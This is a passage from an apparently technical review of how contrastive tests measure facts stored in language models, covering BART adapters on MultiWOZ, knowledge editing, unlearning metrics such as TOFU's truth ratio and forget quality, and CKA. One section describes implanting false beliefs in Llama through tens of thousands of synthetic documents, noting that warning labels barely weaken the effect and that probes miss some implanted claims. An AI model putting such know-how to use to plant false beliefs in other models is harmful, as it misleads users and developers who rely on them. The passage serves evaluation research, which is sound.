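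The results for Seq-BART are puzzling. Emelin and colleagues had trained it on the same databases, yet compared with plain BART it did slightly better on restaurants and attractions, slightly worse on hotels and 4.5 points worse on trains. It is not clear that Seq-BART still retained the facts from the databases when it was tested.

Seq-BART may never have stored the facts properly, the later dialogue training may have overwritten them, or they may have survived in a form that the dialogue setting did not draw out. Emelin and colleagues describe overwriting as a known risk of sequential training, and freezing the adapters protects against it. Testing Seq-BART's memorisation before and after the dialogue training would have distinguished these cases, but the paper reports memorisation accuracy only for the adapters.

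### Why models without the facts score above 70 per cent

Plain BART does far better than random choice, even though the plausibility filter puts it at a disadvantage. Plain BART has no extra parameters, so they can't explain this result, but several other explanations could.

The conversation may contain the answer, which BART can then copy. The rest of the reply can also provide clues. If it mentions Italian food, a swapped-in name like Curry Prince looks wrong whether or not the model has stored anything about either restaurant. BART may also have learned from the dialogue training what Cambridge replies usually look like, including the area code. Plain BART may already store some of the facts, because the places in MultiWOZ are real and some of them have been on the web for years.

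The paper does not report two runs that would have narrowed this down, one with the dialogue removed and one with BART as it was before the dialogue training. The published code includes scripts for a better control. Emelin and colleagues wrote them to reassign the names in the databases, so that one restaurant receives another's entry, and to build new pairs in which the reference agrees with the shuffled database and the distractor agrees with the original. Anything BART had learned about the real restaurants would then lower its score, so that knowledge could not explain a high score from a model taught the shuffled database. The notes describe these scripts as part of planned experiments on updating knowledge, and the paper contains no results from them.

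### Correcting for the baseline

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much the stored facts contributed. Suppose the model can use the relevant fact in a share k of the pairs and always chooses correctly there. In the remaining pairs it does as well as a model without the facts, whose accuracy is g. Its overall accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) · g

and solving for k gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

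For restaurants, with plain BART as the baseline, this is (81.5 − 70.8) / 29.2, or about 37 per cent. The table gives the result for the adapters that combine logits in every domain.

| Domain | Memorisation accuracy | k, against plain BART | k, against random adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 98.1% | 37% | 38% |
| Hotels | 98.2% | 39% | 28% |
| Attractions | 97.6% | 34% | 27% |
| Trains | 93.2% | 73% | 72% |

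These figures depend on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a usable fact always leads the model to the right response, although a familiar name in the distractor could outweigh it. The second is that adding the adapters changes nothing else about the model. The third is that usable facts are spread evenly over the pairs plain BART gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. If the adapters helped only where BART would have failed, usable facts in 10.7 per cent of the restaurant pairs would explain the whole gain. If they mostly duplicated choices BART already got right, the share could be as high as 81.5 per cent. A count of the pairs that BART got wrong and the adapter model got right would help to test the third assumption, but Emelin and colleagues report only totals.

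With the adapters attached, the model still chose wrongly in 18.5 per cent of the restaurant pairs, although it had failed to restore only 1.9 per cent of the restaurant facts, or about 29 of the 1,540. The tested facts are not a random sample, so the two percentages need not match, but the sample would have to be unusual to explain so large a gap. Most of the errors therefore probably concern facts that the adapters could restore in a training sentence.

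The direction of the training may be part of the reason. When a user asks for cheap Italian food and the reply names a restaurant, the model has to go from attributes to a name, which the adapters were never trained to do. Replies about trains more often go from a train to its departure time or price, which could be why trains have the highest k despite the lowest memorisation accuracy. This is a guess, because the paper does not break the scores down by attribute. The train adapters were also trained on about 25 times as many sentences as the restaurant adapters.

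### One adapter or several

A system for tourists has to handle all four domains, so Emelin and colleagues also ran the model with every adapter active at once. Most of the gain disappeared. Plain BART scored 76.5 per cent on the combined pairs, and the adapters raised this to 78.2 or 78.4.

Even this small gain is uncertain. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N independent pairs is

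√(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error is about 0.8 points when p is 0.765 and N is 3,055, the largest number of pairs the paper gives. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, is about 1.1 points, so the 95 per cent interval around the gain of 1.9 points runs from −0.2 to 4.0.

The models were tested on the same pairs, which usually makes a comparison more precise. If plain BART and the adapter model disagreed on only 10 per cent of the pairs, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.6 points and the gain would be clear. If they disagreed on 30 per cent, the standard error would be 1.0 and the gain would be borderline. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. Several pairs come from the same dialogue, which raises the error, and these estimates leave out variation between training runs. Random adapters, which contain no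 facts, shifted the hotel score by 4.1 points.

The evidence for the single-domain gains is stronger. Each domain has around 430 pairs, so the standard error of a difference is roughly 3 points, and all four domains showed gains of 9 to 15 points.

Emelin and colleagues suspected that BART could not select the right adapter for a conversation. To test this, they trained a single adapter on all four databases, which removed the need to choose. BART with this adapter scored 83.0 per cent with combined logits and 85.9 per cent with combined hidden states, up to 9.4 points higher than plain BART. By the formula above, k rises from 8 per cent with separate adapters to 40 per cent with the single adapter.

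The separate adapters' weights were frozen, so any facts they held when used alone were still there when they were used together. Yet their combined score of 78.4 barely differed from the baseline. A tester who saw only that score might have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about Cambridge.

### Choosing a reply and writing one

Emelin and colleagues also had the models write replies without looking anything up. They scored the replies by averaging two rates. The inform rate is the share of turns in which every entity the model names agrees with the database. The success rate is the share in which the model's reply supplies at least as much of the requested information as the human reply.

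| Domain | Plain BART | Adapters, logits combined | Adapters, hidden states combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 54.7 | 46.0 | 53.3 |
| Hotels | 44.3 | 12.6 | 55.9 |
| Trains | 38.2 | 55.0 | 48.6 |
| All four | 54.2 | 61.4 | 62.3 |

For trains, both selection and generation improved. For restaurants, selection rose by more than 10 points while generation fell, by 8.7 points in one version and 1.4 in the other. The difference was largest for the hotel adapters with combined logits, which gained about 11 points in selection and lost 32 in generation. But with all the adapters active, generation gained 7 to 8 points, while selection gained less than 2.

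The hotel collapse looks more like a failure to generate text well than a loss of facts. The same version's BLEU score, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the human reply, fell from 11.53 to 6.5, so its replies had become less like the human ones overall. Emelin and colleagues suggest that the small hotel database made training unstable. A selection test would not reveal such a failure, because the tester supplies the replies.

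That explanation doesn't apply to restaurants. With combined logits, BLEU barely changed (12.59 for plain BART, 12.69 with the adapters), but the content score dropped. The average does not show whether the model named more wrong restaurants or gave less information.

Another reason not to treat the two sets of scores as measurements of one model is that Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each task, with a learning rate 30 times higher for generation. The adapters were the same, but the rest of BART had changed by different amounts. Generation training was also erratic, and the restaurant model with random adapters failed to converge and scored zero.

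### False facts implanted through documents

It can be unclear where a model learned facts about real restaurants. Invented facts leave much less doubt, because they are unlikely to have been in the model's earlier training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model than BART. The claims ranged from absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, to believable ones, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

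Their main method trains the model on synthetic documents. For each claim, they described a world in which it is true, then had another language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim at every opportunity. The technique has since been used for more than false facts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic documents to teach models about the specification for how they should behave.

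Two of the tests in *Believe It or Not* are forced choices. In MCQ Distinguish, the model answers a question with two options, one true and one consistent with the implanted claim. In Context Comparison, the model reads full descriptions of the real world and of one in which the implanted claim is true, then reasons about which is more likely to be real. Both tests show the model the two alternatives together, whereas KPRS scores each reply separately. In the open-ended test, the model answers a question about the topic, and a second model judges which version the answer fits. Unclear answers are discarded.

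In several experiments, the forced choices were harder than the open-ended questions. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, open-ended scores were close to the ceiling even at small sizes, while both forced-choice scores kept rising with size. Some model families scored about 20 per cent lower on the forced choices than Llama did. With 10,000 documents, the more plausible claims did well on the open-ended questions and on MCQ Distinguish, but Context Comparison scores kept improving as the number of documents grew. In Emelin and colleagues' restaurant results, by contrast, selection improved but free writing did not. One likely reason for the difference is that a model given an implanted falsehood has already learned the true version in its original training, and a forced choice shows it that version, while an open question does not.

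The untaught model's scores matter here as much as they do in KPRS. Before any training on the documents, Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability Llama assigned to the false option in the two-option questions. This probability predicted the success of the implanting fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims. For events after the end of Llama's training data, the untaught model often gave the false version the higher probability. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, had been surprising, so the claim that they had not happened seemed more likely. A high score after training on such a claim is therefore hard to interpret without the score from before.

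A model can also pass these tests without having stored the fact. A post on the Alignment Forum, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, describes an attempt to repeat earlier experiments with synthetic documents, using an invented fact about honey spoiling. After training on 10,000 documents, Llama scored between roughly 48 and 78 per cent on four measures, two multiple-choice and two open-ended. Without that training, it scored 100 per cent on all four when prompted to pretend that the fact was true. In the earlier experiments, the multiple-choice measures had been the worst at distinguishing a trained model from one that only had the claim in its prompt.

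Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness, since a model told to pretend did well on the open-ended questions and on MCQ Distinguish. As a remedy, they proposed also telling the model to scrutinise its own reasoning, which lowered its score. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim under such instructions, except when the claim was absurd. The remedy may depend on the wording, though, because in the honey experiment the pretending model still scored close to 100 per cent after similar instructions.

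This worry is small for KPRS, since the prompt contains no database. It matters more broadly for interpreting a correct choice, because a model can make the same choice using either text in the prompt or a fact stored in its weights.

### Stored does not mean true

A model can pass these tests with a false fact, which shows that they measure agreement with the training text. The same is true of KPRS. If the Cambridge database listed the wrong postcode for Pizza Hut, a model that had learned the database perfectly would choose that postcode, and the test would mark it correct.

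Slocum and colleagues went further and labelled the documents as false, with a notice at the top of each saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. When asked, the model could easily recognise from the notice that the documents were false. Training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as before, and implanted only the absurd claims less well. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend did block the effect, because the model stopped making the claim when the instruction was removed.

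A model can retain the old fact after learning the new one. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as the error. Which version a test finds may depend on how the model is questioned, and a single pair of responses records only one version.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Probes whose training examples included implanted claims identified most of the false claims, but missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The researchers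 note that a probe that can separate a claim from real knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim, since the synthetic documents may have left other traces.

Implanting facts in a model can unintentionally disturb other facts. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters also shifted on control statements, while one with 8 billion was more stable on them. An implanting experiment therefore needs pairs about untouched facts as well as pairs about the new ones.

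### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes one association directly, without thousands of documents. A typical edit replaces the object of a sentence, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. A common measure of success is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. This is the KPRS comparison, except that the false answer now counts as correct.

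Slocum and colleagues tested an editing method called AlphaEdit, which searches for a layer of the model that holds the existing fact. It then changes that layer's weights so that the internal pattern for the subject leads to the new object, and restricts the change to disturb other knowledge as little as possible. The method suits short statements. To implant a whole story, Slocum and colleagues had to split it into single sentences. A sentence with too little context lost its link to the others, while too much context blurred the pattern for the subject.

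The edited models often adopted only one aspect of a claim. One model was edited to accept an invented theory about how traders behave, but it did not use the theory when asked to write trading software, whereas the model trained on documents did. Rewording each statement in more ways did not consistently improve the results. A paired test on the edited sentence alone could have given a perfect score to an edit that affected only that sentence.

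A model can score highly on edits without any change to its weights. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's hidden states while it runs. Across six models, this raised the average success rate on CounterFact, a standard collection of factual edits, from 16.8 to 96.3 per cent. Because the weights did not change, the preference for the new object came from the adjustment and would disappear without it.

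## Experiments that compare models trained with and without the facts

Removing a fact from a model, like adding one, raises the question of whether the model can use it afterwards. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training content from a trained model, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book or hazardous technical knowledge. Retraining from scratch without that content would work, but it is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability.

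Such training can change a model's replies without removing the fact. A model may learn to refuse every question about a person, or it may stop producing one particular sentence but give the same information when a user rewords the question. A contrastive test can help because a model that refuses to answer still assigns probabilities to prewritten answers. The result must still be compared with that of a baseline model that lacks the facts, and plain BART, the baseline for KPRS, may already have stored something about real restaurants in Cambridge.

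### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided that problem by inventing the facts. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. To check that the models had learned the facts, they measured how much of each reference answer's wording reappeared, in order, in the model's answer. Llama's score rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after. The starting score was probably above zero because an answer repeats much of the wording of its question.

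The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). For each forget set, Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining authors. They call this the retain model. It starts from the same weights as the full model and gets almost as much practice answering questions about invented authors, but it never sees the ones in the forget set. An ideal unlearning method would produce a model indistinguishable from the retain model.

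Invented facts can still be guessable. In a first draft with 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model that had learned these patterns from some of the authors could have guessed facts about the others. For the final version, Maini and colleagues chose details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

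### The truth ratio

One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The models were trained on the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The test compares a paraphrase of this answer, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", with false versions such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance". GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five false versions for each question.

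The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact words in the training text. If the test compared the original sentence with a newly written false one, the true answer could win because the model had been trained on its wording, even if the model had no usable link between the author and the genre. The test could also miss a fact that remains after unlearning. Unlearning methods usually train against the original sentence, so its probability may collapse while the model still favours the true genre in other wordings.

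Let P(a | q) be the probability of answer a after question q, and |a| its number of tokens. The length-normalised probability is

P̄(a | q) = P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

This is one divided by the perplexity, so the test scores each answer in the same way as KPRS. The truth ratio divides the average score of the five false answers by the score of the paraphrased true one:

R = (1/5) · [P̄(false₁ | q) + … + P̄(false₅ | q)] / P̄(true | q)

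A ratio below 1 means that the model scores the true answer higher than the false ones on average. Suppose the true answer scores 0.60 and the false ones score 0.66, 0.48, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.06. The false answers average 0.36, so R is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. If the true answer were paired with each false one separately, the model would choose correctly in four pairs and wrongly in the one where the false answer scores 0.66. The truth ratio combines all five comparisons and, unlike response selection accuracy, reflects the size of each margin.

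The size of the ratio also depends on the length of the answers. If the true answer is K times as probable as each false one, and all of them have n tokens, then

R = K^(−1/n)

If a model finds the true answer 100 times as probable as a false one (K = 100), the truth ratio R is 0.63 when the answers are 10 tokens long and 0.89 when they are 40. R is higher for the longer answers because they share more words, which bring the per-token averages closer together. A single truth ratio is therefore hard to interpret without another model's ratio on the same question.

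### Several measures with one name

Papers differ in how they calculate the truth ratio. Maini and colleagues print the arithmetic mean shown above. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), they confirmed that they had intended a geometric mean, and their code uses one. *EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) also use the geometric mean.

The geometric mean of the five false answers' scores is the fifth root of their product. One very probable false answer raises it less than it raises the arithmetic mean, so the choice of mean can reverse the result. If the true answer scores 0.2, one false answer 0.9 and the other four 0.1 each, dividing the mean false score by the true score gives 1.30 with the arithmetic mean and 0.78 with the geometric mean. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model favours the false answers, so only the geometric mean suggests that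 this model favours the true one.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared toolkit for testing unlearning, reverses the measure. It divides the true answer's score by the sum of the true and false scores, so a higher value indicates more knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) does the same. *GROM* describes another version for the forget set, which takes the smaller of R and 1/R. This version reaches its maximum of 1 when the model favors neither the true nor the false answers.

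The table applies each version to the earlier example, in which the true answer scores 0.60.

| Version | Value in the example | What suggests that the model has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| False over true, arithmetic mean | 0.60 | A low value |
| False over true, geometric mean | 0.46 | A low value |
| True over true plus false (arithmetic mean of the false scores) | 0.63 | A high value |
| Smaller of R and 1/R (arithmetic mean) | 0.60 | A low value, though a lean towards falsehood also lowers it |

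### From truth ratios to forget quality

To judge an unlearned model, Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with that model and once with the retain model. They compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value x, the test computes the share of ratios in each collection that are at or below x. The statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares over all values of x.

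The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it forget quality. A high value means that the test could not tell the unlearned model from the retain model. With n questions in each collection, their formula for the test gives approximately

p = 2 · exp(−n · D²)

The p-value therefore depends heavily on the number of questions. When D is 0.2, 40 questions give a p-value of 0.40, which counts as good forgetting, while 400 questions give about 0.0000002, which counts as a clear failure. A high forget quality on the smallest forget set may only mean that 40 questions were too few to reveal a difference.

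Maini and colleagues tried the test on Llama models whose training they knew. Any two retain models had similar truth ratios on forget-set authors that neither had seen, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. The next table compares three other models with the retain models for each forget-set size.

| Model compared with the retain model | 400 questions | 200 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
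| Fine-tuned on all 200 authors | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Original Llama, not fine-tuned on any of them | 0.0031 | 0.0297 | 0.165 |
| Random weights | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The test easily detects the model that trained on the facts. Its p-value is far less extreme with 40 questions than with 400, even though the formula implies a larger gap with 40 questions (D is about 0.46, compared with 0.33 with 400). Forget qualities from different forget sets are therefore not comparable.

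The results for the original Llama are more surprising. It was never trained on the invented authors, yet its p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 on two of the three sets. Maini and colleagues had expected high p-values here and describe these as high. The original Llama probably differs from the retain model because the retain model was trained on at least 180 other authors and learned what answers in this collection usually look like. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the retain model, so a model can score low without having the facts.

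Maini and colleagues also warn that a model reduced to gibberish could score well, because it may give true and false answers similar probabilities. Their model with random weights did not score well, and was about as easy to distinguish from the retain model as the one that knew all the answers. They also tested four simple unlearning methods. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 40-question set, and on the larger forget sets the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality together with a separate measure of how well the model still answers other questions.

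### Thirty models with the facts and thirty without

Dorna and colleagues tested how often a metric is right across many models, which comparing only two models cannot show. They trained 30 versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the facts about 20 of the invented authors and 30 versions without those facts, then scored all 60 with 12 metrics.

Dorna and colleagues varied the training so that a metric could not succeed just by recognising a familiar text format. The models with the facts learned them from the original questions and answers, from reworded answers or from biographies. The models without the facts all trained on the other 180 authors, and some also trained on wrong answers to the test questions or on biographies of real celebrities. The researchers used five learning rates for each of these six kinds of training text and saved the model after 5 and after 10 passes through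 the text.

They summarised each metric by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 30 models in each group there are 900 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means the model with the facts scored higher in about 855 of them. KPRS is similar, but it compares pairs of replies instead of pairs of models.

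*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) applies the same check to 20 metrics. The table gives the truth ratio and four simpler metrics from both studies.

| Metric | What it measures | AUC, 2025 | AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | Paraphrased true answer against false ones | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.891 |
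| Probability | Trained answer alone | 0.82 | 0.816 |
| ROUGE | Overlap between the model's written answer and the reference | 0.79 | 0.722 |
| Paraphrased probability | Paraphrased true answer alone | 0.71 | 0.707 |

The first and last rows provide the best evidence here for the contrastive format. Both metrics score a paraphrase of the true answer, but the truth ratio also compares it with false answers, and its AUC is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the other metric. As with other matched pairs, the comparison removes much of the effect of what the answers share. This matters because a model trained on wrong answers to the same questions may assign high probability to every part of the sentence about Carmen Montenegro except the genre.

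Part of the gain may arise because a third of the models without the facts were trained on wrong answers, which could have made them favour false answers in general. That would lower their truth ratio scores (in the version where higher means more knowledge) below those of a model that had not been trained on facts about the authors. Dorna and colleagues generated the wrong training answers separately from the ones in the test, which limits this effect but may not remove it. They do not report an AUC that excludes these models.

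The lead over extraction strength is less certain. With 30 independent models on each side, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.95 and 0.07 for an AUC of 0.71. Each training run supplied two of the models, so they are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Chance could explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.92, though the gap between 0.95 and 0.71 is still too wide for that. The second study adds little independent support because it used pools of the same design, on the same authors and with the same size of Llama.

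Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, repeated the check with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, and got a different ranking. The truth ratio reached an AUC of only 0.814, compared with 0.870 for ROUGE, 0.924 for the plain probability of the answer, and 0.991 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a retain model, which did best. The advantage of the contrastive format on the invented authors does not extend to every collection of facts or every kind of model.

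### Good separation, poor stability

The models in these two pools were trained either with or without the facts, and none was later trained to unlearn or suppress them. A metric that separates these models may still fail to detect facts in a model that has learned to suppress them.

Dorna and colleagues tested for this problem a second way, using roughly 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they kept the models that had forgotten the facts according to that metric and had lost at most a fifth of their general usefulness. They then briefly trained these models and a retain model on the facts and compared how much their scores changed. If the retain model's score rose by 0.1 and an unlearned model's by 0.2, the unlearned model got a relearning score of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

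The truth ratio averaged 0.43 on the relearning test. Many models that had forgotten the facts according to this metric regained them much faster than a model seeing them for the first time, which suggests that traces of the facts had remained. Paraphrased probability scored 0.98 on relearning, although it was the worst of the 12 metrics at separating the two pools. The truth ratio scored higher, at 0.92, on the test that reduced the precision of the models' weights.

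Lee and colleagues found an even sharper contrast using a formula that penalises changes in either direction. The truth ratio scored 0.996 when they reduced the precision of the weights but 0.234 after relearning. Its overall score, which combines these results with its AUC of 0.947, was 0.542. The truth ratio looks mediocre on this overall score, but only their own measure, based on the models' internal states, separated the two pools better. The separation is more relevant to KPRS because nobody had trained BART to hide the contents of its adapters.

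### The choice of reference answer

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, criticize forget quality because it depends on which version of the true answer the tester uses. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the invented authors, then tried to make it forget two of them by gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the trained answers. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0.

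Unlearning appeared to improve the model's forget quality greatly, from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about the parents of one of the forgotten authors, the model still repeated the trained answer word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. Forget quality fell to −31.05 when Cho and colleagues calculated it with the original answers instead of the paraphrases.

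The last figure is too extreme to be an exact p-value for 40 questions, and may come from an approximation in the software. An exact test would give about −22.7 even if the two sets of truth ratios did not overlap at all. The direction of the result does not depend on this figure, because Cho and colleagues also plotted the scores of the individual answers, and the unlearned model still gave the original wording a high probability. They found a similar drop in forget quality when they tried to make the model forget 20 authors.

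Maini and colleagues introduced the paraphrase to find knowledge that remained after the trained sentence was gone. Here it had the opposite effect, because the trained sentence remained while the truth ratios for the paraphrases moved closer to those of the retain model. A test that uses any single reference answer can therefore miss knowledge that remains.

No one seems to have published a defence of forget quality against this objection, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still uses the measure. But Maini and colleagues' own rules partly address the objection. A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the threshold of 0.05, so the model still failed the test for forgetting. The improvement from −20.73 would mislead only someone who used the scores to rank methods. Maini and colleagues also measured the probability of the original answers and how much the model's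 replies overlapped with them. Either measure would have exposed an answer that the model repeated word for word.

As an alternative, Cho and colleagues propose a measure with no fixed reference answers, which they call FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). They draw 100 answers to each question from the retain model and 100 from the unlearned model, and calculate how probable each answer is under both. If p_r and p_u are these two probabilities, then

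FADE = average of log(p_r / p_u) over the retain model's answers + average of log(p_u / p_r) over the unlearned model's answers

The expected value of FADE is zero if the unlearned model and the retain model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. By this measure, many unlearning methods moved the model further from the retain model, even when forget quality improved.

FADE measures something broader than whether the model has a fact. A model that has forgotten everything but now writes longer or stranger answers would also score badly. Like forget quality, FADE requires a retain model. *TILDE* (2026), which applies FADE to image generators, describes building such a model as the main practical difficulty. A test of a particular fact that used several paraphrases, each with matching false versions, would be closer to what KPRS measures, although Cho and colleagues doubt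 that any fixed set of answers could cover all the ways a fact can resurface.

### Sixty models and one fact

An AUC of 0.95 means that the truth ratio, measured on 400 questions, can usually be used to distinguish a model trained on a group of facts from one that was not. It does not imply that the ratio is right 95 per cent of the time about one fact in one model, because averaging over many questions can turn a weak signal from each into a strong one for the whole model.

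A test can separate models trained with the facts from models trained without them almost perfectly and still give very little information about which facts each model can use. Suppose that models without the facts choose the true answer in 50 per cent of pairs, and models with the facts in 60 per cent. On 400 independent pairs, they average 200 and 240 correct choices, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 14. A model with the facts then outscores one without them about 99.8 per cent of the time, for an AUC of 0.998. On a single pair, with ties counted as half, the AUC is only 0.55.

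An average can hide large differences between the facts left in an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues examined one model trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Their internal measure runs from 0, where a fact is fully intact, to 1, where the model has no more knowledge of it than the retain model. The average over 361 questions was 0.076, which suggests that almost everything had survived. But yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while questions about names, book titles and other details each averaged below 0.05.

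Testing one fact properly would take many models trained with it and many trained without it, all scored on the same pair. The tester could then calculate an AUC for that fact alone and see whether a model's choice depended on having learned the fact. The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition proposed this kind of comparison for individual training examples. Maini and colleagues rejected it for language models because it requires more than 500 copies of the model. Copies trained without the fact usually do not exist for a finished model from another developer.

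## Measurements on models whose training was not controlled

Most language models come without a record of the facts in their training text. If such a model picks the false reply, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored in a form that the test's wording doesn't retrieve. Emelin and colleagues could better judge which explanation applied because they had separately tested whether the facts were stored.

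Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but recalled them much less often, with a gap that often exceeded 25 points. A wrong answer about a little-known subject is therefore weak evidence that one of these models lacks the fact. In smaller models, more of the errors come from facts that the model never encoded.

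A correct choice is also ambiguous, since the model may have inferred the fact from related ones or picked up a clue in the wording. Because there is no comparable model that lacks the fact, the tester has to design the comparison between responses to rule out as many of these explanations as possible.

### Changing the relation instead of the answer

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, kept the answer fixed and changed the statement around it. They call the method Contrastive Knowledge Assessment (CKA). It treats a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o. The tester replaces the true relation, such as "is the subclass of", with a false one that calls for the same type of object, such as "is the parent class of", and checks whether the object becomes less probable. With several false relations r′, the score is

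CKA(s, r, o) = [P(o | s, r) + α] / [average of P(o | s, r′) + α]

Dong and colleagues count the model as wrong about a fact if the fact's score is below 1. The constant α keeps the ratio stable when the probabilities are very small. It moves every score towards 1 but never across it, so it doesn't affect which facts pass.

CKA changes the relation because there are far fewer relations than entities, which makes it practical to write the false versions by hand. KPRS compares two values in the same sentence, so a familiar name has an advantage over a rare one. In CKA, the same object appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If familiarity makes that object ten times as probable in every statement about the subject, the factor of ten cancels when α is 0.

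Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Adi Shankara. Their model ranked "Hindu" first when asked which religion he was affiliated with, which a ranking test would count as knowledge. But it also ranked "Hindu" first when asked which religion he was against. The CKA score was 0.98, so the fact failed the test. That score does not prove that the model lacked the fact, because a model that had stored it would also score close to 1 if its predictions barely depended on the word "against".

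CKA also handles questions with several right answers. For a country that borders Germany, the model's top three answers were France, Russia and Austria, so a test that accepts only the top answer would mark "Czech Republic" as unknown. "Czech Republic" scored 4.45 on CKA, because CKA compares it only with the same answer in other statements, not with Germany's other neighbours. KPRS needs its exclusion rule for such questions.

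Averaging the false relations has the drawback that a fact can fail because of a single false statement in which the object is much more probable than in the others. Suppose the object has a probability of 0.02 in the true statement and 0.09, 0.001 and 0.001 in three false ones. It is more probable in the true statement than in two of the false ones, but the three false probabilities average about 0.031, so the score is 0.65 and the fact fails.

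### A false rate of nearly half

Dong and colleagues applied CKA to T5, a model trained to restore missing stretches of text. They sampled facts from T-REx, a collection that matches database facts with natural text, and wrote three false templates for each relation. They then tried to correct the model in two ways. First, they added a small network, CaliNet, to T5's last decoder layer and trained only that network on several wordings of each true fact. Separately, they continued training all of T5's weights on the same sentences. The table gives the false rate, the percentage of test items with a score below 1.

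| Model | Facts | Original T5 | With CaliNet | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 100 | 48.10 | 17.09 | 13.29 |
| T5-base | 1,000 | 51.34 | 18.30 | 18.23 |
| T5-large | 100 | 46.20 | 15.19 | 14.56 |
| T5-large | 1,000 | 45.04 | 20.84 | 17.16 |

Dong and colleagues conclude from the first column that T5 stores nearly half of the facts incorrectly. This conclusion is too strong, because a score below 1 could also mean that the model lacks the fact or that the prompt did not elicit it. It is also unclear what false rate a model without the facts would have. If the four probabilities came from the same symmetrical distribution, the rate would be 50 per cent. If one of the four were usually much larger than the rest, the rate would approach 75 per cent, since the true statement would have the largest probability only a quarter of the time. The wording of the templates could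 raise or lower the rate.

Another of their measurements suggests that T5-base had some information about the facts. Before any correction, the model's perplexity was 87.21 for the right objects and 219.18 for false objects of the same type. This comparison is closer to KPRS because it changes the object. It can also favor familiar objects, an advantage that CKA removes, so the two results may differ.

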